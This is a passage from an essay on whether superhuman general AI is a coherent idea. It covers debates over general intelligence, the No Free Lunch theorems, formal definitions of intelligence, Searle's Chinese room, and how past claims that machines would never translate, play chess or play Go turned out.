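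GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 makes that harder, although developers can train models on games similar to the ones in the test. A better test would give machines and people the same work for months while customers, colleagues and goals changed. Landgrebe and Smith cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the damage AI-written code can cause, but they also call language models very effective for programming when people carefully review the output. Programmers also cause outages without AI, and colleagues review their code to catch mistakes, so the Amazon outages support the argument only if AI causes more outages than people do on comparable work.

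## Is superhuman general intelligence a coherent idea?

Landgrebe and Smith think the idea of a machine as intelligent as a person is clear enough, but argue that nobody could build one. Other skeptics object to the idea itself. Some say that no intelligence is general, including ours. Others say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so a machine can't simply have more of it than people do. Still others follow the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer has no real intelligence, however well it performs.

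### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasons and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", but that human intelligence is highly specialized. We are bad at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

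Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he thinks brains are general in roughly the same way as a Turing machine, an idealized computer. With enough time, memory and data, such a system could learn anything computable. As for chess, Hassabis found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

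LeCun and three coauthors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. We feel general, they write, because we can't perceive our blind spots. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen is objectively good at chess, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

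Hassabis is talking about what people could do in principle, and LeCun about what they can do in practice. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, but at one step per second they would need more than 30 years to do the billion steps a phone can do in about a second.

Neither position is an argument against superhuman AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be "as intelligent as humans in all domains". He objects only to the word "general" and prefers the term artificial superintelligence. He took the same position in a 2024 lecture, according to *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024).

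Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field instead aim for a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Such a system would count as superhuman AI once it had learned enough of those tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a machine that folds both proteins and laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist, because when finite energy is divided among infinitely many tasks, the energy available for each approaches zero. But human mental work doesn't consist of infinitely many unrelated tasks. A machine that has learned algebra for physics doesn't have to relearn it for economics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, and that one large model can contain specialized parts and send each question to the right one.

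A general system also doesn't have to beat specialized programs to be superhuman. If the best person scores 80 on a test, a specialized program scores 99 and a general one scores 95, the general program is still superhuman on that test.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, when he says that nothing can be completely general. The AI researcher François Chollet also relied on them in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that because no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus.

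To see how the theorem works, suppose that a lamp is either on or off each day. A learner sees its state on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict its state on Wednesday. A method called Same predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and a method called Switch predicts the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Same | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | right | wrong |
| on | on | off | wrong | right |
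| on | off | on | wrong | right |
| on | off | off | right | wrong |
| off | on | on | right | wrong |
| off | on | off | wrong | right |
| off | off | on | wrong | right |
| off | off | off | right | wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight cases, and no other method can do better. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, the lamp is on in one of the two remaining cases and off in the other.

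*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a stronger version, in which all methods produce any given level of error in the same number of possible situations. For example, if the learner also had to predict Thursday, any method would get both days right in a quarter of the situations, one day right in half, and neither right in a quarter.

This depends on treating the cases as equally likely. Suppose instead that the lamp stays as it was 90% of the time. All eight sequences are still possible, but "on, on, on" now has a probability of 40.5% and "on, off, on" only 0.5%. Same is right 90% of the time and Switch 10%.

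*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the assumption of equal likelihood "seems absurd" in any real situation. If it were true, human brains would be useless too, because past experience would not help anyone predict what came next.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates the theorem with two scientists who have the same list of learning methods. Both test each method on data it hasn't seen, but one picks the best method and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. This average gives every possible problem equal weight, and Wolpert never claimed that the world is like that. Scientists still pick the best method, which means that they assume something about the problems they will meet.

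Wolpert adds that showing the world is orderly doesn't justify any particular method. A lamp that changes every day is as orderly as one that never changes, but Same would be wrong about the changing lamp every time. LeCun and Chollet are right that a method has to suit the kind of order in the problem, so the theorem rules out a learner that excels at every conceivable problem.

The no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out one method that works on nearly everything people care about. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data from very different fields are alike in that short programs can describe them. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Most possible data can't be compressed much. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened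 by 20 bits or more. Real data usually compress far more than that, and neural networks tend to favor simple patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables contain nothing like the edges and shapes in a photograph, but the networks still learned patterns that also applied to new data. The researchers also point out that one design, the transformer, has replaced many methods that engineers had built for single tasks.

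A related theorem covers searching for the best solution to a problem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods do equally well on a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among any problem's possible solutions must always produce another problem in the set. This condition rarely holds. For example, shuffling the heights on a map among its locations would produce noise instead of hills. Real landscapes have hills, so walking uphill is a better way to find a high point than wandering at random.

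Like the Ingenia theorem, these results leave open how hard the problems are that a human-level machine would actually face.

### What counts as general?

*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper, measures a system's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated mix, within a stated budget. Suppose a machine scores 90% on routine office work and 20% on emergencies. Its average is 83% if emergencies make up a tenth of the tasks, and 55% if they make up half. No mix of tasks is the correct one, so neither figure is the machine's true generality.

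The paper also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a machine no longer count as AGI. This is a problem only for a machine that barely passes. If scores range from 0% to 100%, replacing 1% of the tasks can't lower the average by more than one percentage point. Slightly altering every task is a bigger problem, because a machine may fail at versions it isn't used to. People have the same weakness, and most fluent readers are much slower at reading mirrored text.

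According to another result in the paper, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is AGI. The reasoning is similar to the proof that no program solves the halting problem, and it applies to most interesting properties of programs, including the ability to beat Carlsen at chess. People learned that some programs have that ability by watching them play.

### Better without a single score

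Kevin Kelly's main objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* is that intelligence has many dimensions, so one mind can't be higher than another on a single ladder. An invented example shows how much of this a believer in superhuman AI can accept. Three people and two machines take the same three tests, with these percentage scores:

| | Mathematics | Medical diagnosis | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
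| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 45 | 85 | 55 |
| Chloe | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 88 |
| Machine B | 99 | 95 | 30 |

Kelly is right about the people, because nobody can say which of them is the most intelligent without deciding how much each test matters. If the three tests count equally, Ben comes first with an average of about 62, while Ana and Chloe each average 60. If mathematics counts for half, Ana comes first with 67.5.

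But Machine A beats all three people on every test, so it ranks above them however the tests are weighted. The scores don't need a meaningful unit either, because Machine A would still beat all three people on every test if we squared every score or used any other scale that kept the order within each column. A machine can therefore be superhuman even if "intelligence" isn't a single quantity.

Kelly's objection does apply to Machine B. It has a higher average than anyone if the tests count equally, but it is the worst translator of the five. Whether it is more intelligent than Chloe therefore depends on how much translation matters.

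Kelly also doubts that anything like Machine A can exist, because "you cannot optimize every dimension". He thinks a mind that does everything will do nothing very well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, points out that people who are good at one kind of reasoning are usually above average at others, which would be surprising if mental abilities competed. Many of the brain's trade-offs come from its biology. The reply accepts that machines will have their own trade-offs, but says there is no reason why these should limit them to the human level on the tasks that matter.

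### Why nobody can say how much better

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure shows how much more capable one AI system is than another. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but AI capability has no such scale. If one student gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to conclude that the first is 50% better.

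Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, much as an IQ test combines many puzzles. Like the scale that Ho and colleagues built, it compares a model's capability with each benchmark's difficulty, and it assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. A model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 27%, so the index puts them three units apart. The curve's shape is a convention, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data equally well but would change the distances between models.

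METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, but that length doesn't seem to be proportional to capability. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Games come closest to having a real scale, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. Lewis has doubts even about games, because the best chess programs would never lose to a person, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

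If Lewis is right, it makes little sense to say that a model is twice as capable as its predecessor. Claims that progress is speeding up or leveling off are also doubtful, unless they are about a particular measurement such as pretraining loss. But he accepts that benchmarks can usually rank systems correctly, and a machine only has to rank above the best humans, by any margin, to be superhuman.

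### The uneven systems of 2026

Today's best systems resemble Machine B. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because by the time a machine matches the median person at its weakest tasks, it will be far ahead at its strongest.

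In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun blames such gaps on how developers train language models. Developers can cover the common questions, but they will always miss some rarer ones. A system that seemed amazingly smart can then look stupid, because it appears not to know something basic when asked an unfamiliar version of a question.

In the 2024 lecture that Currin reports, LeCun said that language models could pass the bar exam but cars still couldn't drive themselves everywhere, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. AI has improved greatly since then, so this contrast is weak evidence about the newest systems.

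A benchmark average above the human average therefore wouldn't make these systems superhuman at nearly all mental work. But the gaps are evidence about present machines, not about whether the concept is coherent. Developers can keep looking for areas where a machine does badly and trying to improve them.

### Formal definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single score for intelligence in 2007 that covers every environment a computer could simulate. In simplified notation, the intelligence of an agent π is

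Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. Because simple environments count for more, the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't make all agents equal.

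The score gives "more intelligent" an exact meaning, but nobody can calculate it, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. If a different language shortens one description by 20 bits, that environment counts about a million times as much. Two people who chose different languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

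Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. That is a good objection to requiring a perfect score, but it doesn't show that one agent can't score higher than another, or higher than a person.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as theoretical background for their comparison of machines with large groups of experts. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. An unrestricted group could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine could outperform the group.

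They also considered calling a machine superintelligent if it did practically as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This standard may be much harder to meet, since people might still be able to help a machine that already outperformed any group working without it.

Chollet later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). Goldfeder and colleagues adopt a similar standard.

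| Definition | Tasks | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | expected reward | nobody can calculate it |
| Chollet | a stated range of tasks | efficiency of learning new skills | hard to measure what a system already knows |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks of human interest | performance compared with large groups of experts | nobody can assemble such groups for every task |
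| Goldfeder and colleagues | all human tasks, and useful ones beyond them | speed of learning new tasks | they leave "useful" undefined |

These definitions could give different results for the same machine. A machine that already did every job better than people but learned new jobs slowly would do well by the standard of Genewein and colleagues and badly by Chollet's. People could agree about everything this machine did and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent.

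### Does a machine have to understand?

Searle's objection is about what goes on inside a machine. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back the characters they prescribe. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

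He later put the argument more formally:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols.
2. Minds have thoughts that are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols isn't enough to make them about anything.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to have a mind.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics say this might create a separate understanding of Chinese in his head that he isn't aware of. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

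In 2014 Searle used this view against *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines might surpass us and cause a catastrophe. Searle argued in *The New York Review of Books* that computers have no intelligence, beliefs or desires of their own, and that people only interpret them as having these. He reasoned that a machine without motives can't decide to destroy humanity, so the danger Bostrom describes isn't real.

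Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. A chess program has no desire to win in Searle's sense, but it will still take an undefended queen. Similarly, a program that pursued a harmful goal could do damage without wanting anything.

Searle's Chinese room argument also assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he could have imagined a rule book that produced better answers than any speaker could give. The argument therefore can't show that machines will perform worse than people. Someone might say that a machine without understanding is bound to fail at some task, but then the dispute is about which task, and people can test that.

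Goldfeder and colleagues set Searle's objection aside because engineers have no test that could prove it wrong. The objection may still matter for other questions, such as whether a machine can suffer. Searle also accepted that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he regarded people as thinking machines.

### When a conceptual objection succeeds

A conceptual objection refutes a claim if it shows that every precise version of the claim is contradictory. The No Free Lunch theorem shows this for a learner that beats all others on every possible problem, and the undecidability of the halting problem shows it for a program that answers every mathematical question correctly.

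Some claims about superhuman AI fail because their terms don't apply. In 2017 the investor Masayoshi Son predicted that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population, converted to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top rank among 8 billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and nobody could hold such a rank. Son's prediction was therefore neither true nor false as stated, but he could have predicted what computers would be able to do instead.

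Most objections to the idea of general intelligence disappear once someone specifies the tasks, the people used for comparison, and the time and tools each side may use. These objections show only that the claim needed a better definition. We can compare intelligence without a complete theory of it, just as people could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice long before physicists had a theory of temperature.

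"Nearly all mental work" remains vague even then, because the result can depend on how people divide the work into tasks. Suppose a machine beats the best people at 95 of 100 tasks. If a skeptic splits each of the other five into 20 narrower ones, and people still win them all, the machine wins only 95 of 195, or less than half. The two sides would have to agree on a list before the test, especially since people have often raised their standards after a machine met them. The vagueness affects only machines that still lose at something, because one that won every task would be superhuman on either list.

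## How have past claims that machines would never do something turned out?

A never claim is a confident statement that machines will never do some named thing. If nobody remembers the claim's original wording, it is easier to raise the standard after a machine has met it. Several famous never claims were narrower than people now think. Some covered a single machine or method, some came with a deadline, and some were not predictions at all. Many fit none of the four kinds of impossibility well, because the skeptic's real reason was that nobody knew how to make a machine do it.

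### Originality and feeling

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published *Notes by the Translator*, a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was describing one design, though people often quote her as if she meant all computers. Nobody ever built the engine, so her claim about it was never tested. She also thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in suitable symbols.

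More generally, her claim is that a computer can't produce anything its programmers don't already know how to produce. Programmers still have to supply instructions, even if these only tell a network how to adjust its own parameters. But nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI knew how to prove VP ≠ VNP when they trained the models that proved it. The claim wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, as Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He also wrote that his own machines often surprised him.

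In a June 1949 lecture, published as *The mind of mechanical man*, the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. People instead remember him as saying that no machine would ever write a sonnet. Machines now write sonnets, and in 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers could not tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

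Jefferson said that no mechanism could ever feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. This is a conceptual claim, and nobody has confirmed or refuted it. He accepted that a machine could easily be made to signal such feelings, and so ruled out in advance any evidence from what a machine does.

Turing replied that by this standard you could be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. He suggested questioning the machine about its poem. An examiner could ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine might answer that the line wouldn't scan. If the examiner then suggested "a winter's day", which does scan, it might answer that nobody wants to be compared to one. Language models now handle such questions easily, which would have satisfied Turing but not necessarily Jefferson.

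### Turing's explanation of never claims

Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He wrote that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he thought most of them rested on induction. In his account, people had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and naturally concluded that machines have to be like that.

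Turing thought such claims were a poor use of induction because people had seen too small a part of what was possible. He compared them to English children, who might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of existing machines' limitations to their small memory.

The limits of past machines are a reasonably good guide to the limits of new machines of the same kind. We can be confident without a proof, for example, that the next steam engine won't understand language. But predictions based on past machines are unreliable when engineers change the design, and people who claimed that machines would never do something were usually talking about all machines.

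Machines now have most of the abilities on the list that people can test by observation. Models learn from experience during training, do new mathematics and make mistakes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to act like a particular kind of person. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Whether a machine can fall in love or enjoy strawberries is as undecided as Jefferson's claim, because the answer depends on what the machine feels.

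### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was probably the only person working mainly on machine translation in the early 1950s. By the end of the decade he was its best-known critic. His most famous argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), uses a story about a boy called John who finds his lost toy box. The next sentence in the story is "The box was in the pen."

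In the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box, "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, although any competent reader does so at once. Readers know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and no dictionary or grammar contains that information.

Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field of machine translation. Weaver suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words settle the meaning only for an intelligent reader, who already knows facts the text leaves out, such as the sizes of the objects in his story.

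Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them in the right circumstances. Macklovitch (1995) likewise points out that the pen sentence requires reasoning as well as knowledge of sizes, since the program has to use the fact that a container must be larger than what is in it.

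### How much did Bar-Hillel rule out?

The claim's scope varies even within the 1960 work. The appendix containing the pen argument says that fully automatic, high-quality translation will not come "in the foreseeable future", while the main text, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, calls it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His plainest "never" claim is in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), which says that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

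His standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and he thought machines could produce rough translations alone or good ones with a human editor. He considered literature much harder. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) begins by listing what the translator of a novel needs, including imagination, creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and times. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had given up all hope that a machine would translate a real work of literature acceptably.

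He had also described how his claim could prove wrong. In *Machine Translation* (1953) he wrote that accurate automatic translation would need storage for "trillions of bits", programs that could learn, or a combination of the two. In 1960 he still wrote that machines unable to learn would never translate consistently well, but he left learning machines out of his survey. By 1962 he called hopes for them premature at best. His argument is about knowledge that people would have to write down, which is narrower than his phrase "imaginable program" suggests.

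The 1962 article adds an economic argument. Suppose a human translation of a page of a Russian scientific article costs £2 and a machine translation costs about the same. A hundred scientists, whose time costs £1 an hour, read the page. Each needs six minutes for the human translation and twelve for the clumsier machine translation. Including reading time, the human translation costs £12 and the machine translation £22. Even if the price of machine translation fell to £1, the total would still be £21. The calculation was sound, but it assumed that machine translations would stay hard to read.

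### Who was right about translation?

Bar-Hillel was right about the near future. He was sure that one American group had exaggerated its results, and said that anyone who saw the details of its method would need no more than a week to find a Russian sentence it got wrong. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding collapsed.

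He explained the early optimism with the example of a 20-word sentence that has tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces the possibilities to 81. The remaining four words are the hard ones, so the program is further from finished than it looks. He thought the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

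The last part did take decades. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began building programs that learned from large collections of translated text, although Bar-Hillel had warned his colleagues against overestimating statistics. Neural networks replaced most of these programs in the 2010s.

Even then, sentences like the one about the pen were difficult. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of similar puzzles. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to work out what "it" is. A translator into French has to know this too, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. By 2019 the best programs answered about 90% of the original set correctly, and today's language models easily interpret the sentence about the box in the pen.

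Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that nobody could give a machine that knowledge. People didn't have to write the encyclopedia, because neural networks picked up much of the knowledge by learning to predict text. The networks work out facts about chairs as needed, as he said people do, instead of storing an infinite list. Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words to settle a word's meaning also worked better than Bar-Hillel expected, since those words are usually enough for a machine that already has some knowledge of boxes and pens.

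He was criticizing hand-written dictionaries and rules, but the method that succeeded was the one he had set aside. It needed about as much storage as he had guessed in 1953. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

Whether the 1962 claim still holds depends on the kind of text. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to compare the machine and human versions. The translators found no clear difference in accuracy when judging single sentences, but preferred the human versions when reading whole articles. Language models have since made it much easier to keep a long text consistent. The best systems now often match an average translator on ordinary prose in widely used languages. Whether they can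 do the same for literature is still disputed, and languages with little written material remain difficult.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Bar-Hillel's point about infinite facts in a broader attack on AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who mistook an early success for a step toward gold. *AI prediction case study 2*, by Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues, calls the paper "famously combative".

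In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT and lost badly. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recalls the pleasure of arranging the game. A computing newsletter printed the moves with only a quotation from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

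The original wording supports Dreyfus. The sentence begins with "Still" and says that the world chess championship is only two years away. He was mocking Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The programs Dreyfus knew about were poor. One had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, although Papert notes that its programmers hadn't finished debugging it.

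But the rest of the paper does make predictions. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in one where he expected computers to succeed "to only a small extent". He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". His claim covers only digital computers, since he thought the brain itself was a different kind of information processor.

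Papert argued that Greenblatt's chess program was a problem for Dreyfus whether or not it was a significant development. If a program that played respectable tournament chess was not significant, the limit on what machines could do lay beyond what most people can do, so researchers who aimed at ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves. If it was significant, Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place, and there was no reason to trust his method elsewhere.

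### Counting out and zeroing in

Dreyfus's argument about chess starts with an interview in which a player says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called noticing the piece zeroing in and working through the moves counting out. He argued that the player can't have found the piece by checking every possibility, because people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. In his view, players are vaguely aware of the whole board, and this awareness draws their attention to the part that matters.

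He thought a digital computer could only "count out", or check possibilities one by one. The possibilities multiply so quickly that the computer has to ignore most of them, and any simple rule for ignoring moves will sometimes discard the best one. He conceded that for chess this was a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate the whole game.

Papert complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities, and that his theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had put checkers in an easier category than chess because a program can search far enough ahead to play checkers well. Papert suggested about 7 legal moves per position in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead means checking about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The chess figure was enormous for a computer in 1965. IBM's Deep Blue, which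 beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed less than four seconds to examine that many.

Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out" and had said would not be enough. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that this approach taught researchers little about intelligence in general and distracted them from more useful work. That supports Dreyfus's view that people play chess differently, but a machine could still win without playing as people do.

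Later programs learned to zero in on the moves worth examining. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network to do this by playing chess against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at the same company described a chess-playing transformer that runs on a digital computer and judges positions without searching through future moves. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Its training did rely partly on counting out moves, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

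### What Dreyfus said about language

Dreyfus made a stronger claim about language, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns than he did about chess. He called this area "totally intractable" for digital computers, and his table listed "None" as the type of program that could handle it. This claim has had less attention than the one about chess, but it failed more completely.

One of his arguments was that a machine can't examine every fact that might be relevant, and if it ignores some, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. For example, someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. Papert replied that people also overlook things and sometimes do worse than other people. The argument shows that a machine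 can't be infallible, but nobody had required it to be.

Another argument began with the fact that a word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn. Dreyfus thought that a computer, which needs everything to be definite, would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any of them. People avoid this circularity by leaving meanings a little vague until they need more precision.

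Transformers avoid this problem in a similar way. The network starts with a rough list of numbers for each word. Each layer then adjusts the lists using the surrounding words, so no word's meaning has to be final before the others are worked out.

Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This fairly describes a neural network, but today's networks run as programs on ordinary digital chips. Researchers did need another way to process information, as Dreyfus argued, but he was wrong that it would require another kind of machine.

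In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) later narrowed his target mainly to programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and most researchers have since come to agree with him about the limits of such programs. He doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do unless they also had human needs and a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they converse and translate well. But they also make mistakes that no person would make, so he may have been partly right that such networks would generalize differently from people.

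Dreyfus was more accurate about dates than the optimists he attacked. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. He also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967. Before then, one expert praised a program for finding a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which the expert said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around the year 300.

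### Too many possibilities

In 1973 the British government's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. Like Dreyfus, he found the results disappointing. He blamed combinatorial explosion and thought programs did well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs, he wrote, played like experienced club amateurs. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

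Lighthill was advising on funding and forecasting roughly the next 25 years, though people sometimes remember him as having declared AI impossible. He expected industrial automation and computer studies of the brain to prosper separately, and the attempt to join them by building robots to fail. He was right about robots. Nobody had a general-purpose one by 1998, and there is still no robot that can do most of the physical jobs a person can. He was wrong about chess, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov shortly before 1998. He was right that a general program can't search through everything, but he didn't expect programs to acquire the detailed knowledge they need by learning.

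Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a *New York Times* article on Go by George Johnson quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played the game, as saying that it might take "a hundred years" for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". Hut was giving a tentative estimate of when computers would win, rather than claiming that they never would.

Hut had good reasons for his forecast. A typical Go position allows more than 200 moves, far more than in chess, and it is hard to write a formula for working out who is ahead. Hut said that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. But his forecast depended on programs having to win the way Deep Blue had. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to recognize good moves and positions from human games and from playing against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, less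 than 19 years after Hut's forecast.

Go programs have since become much stronger, but not unbeatable. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, beat one of the best programs in 14 games out of 15, using a trick that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, and it failed to detect the threat.

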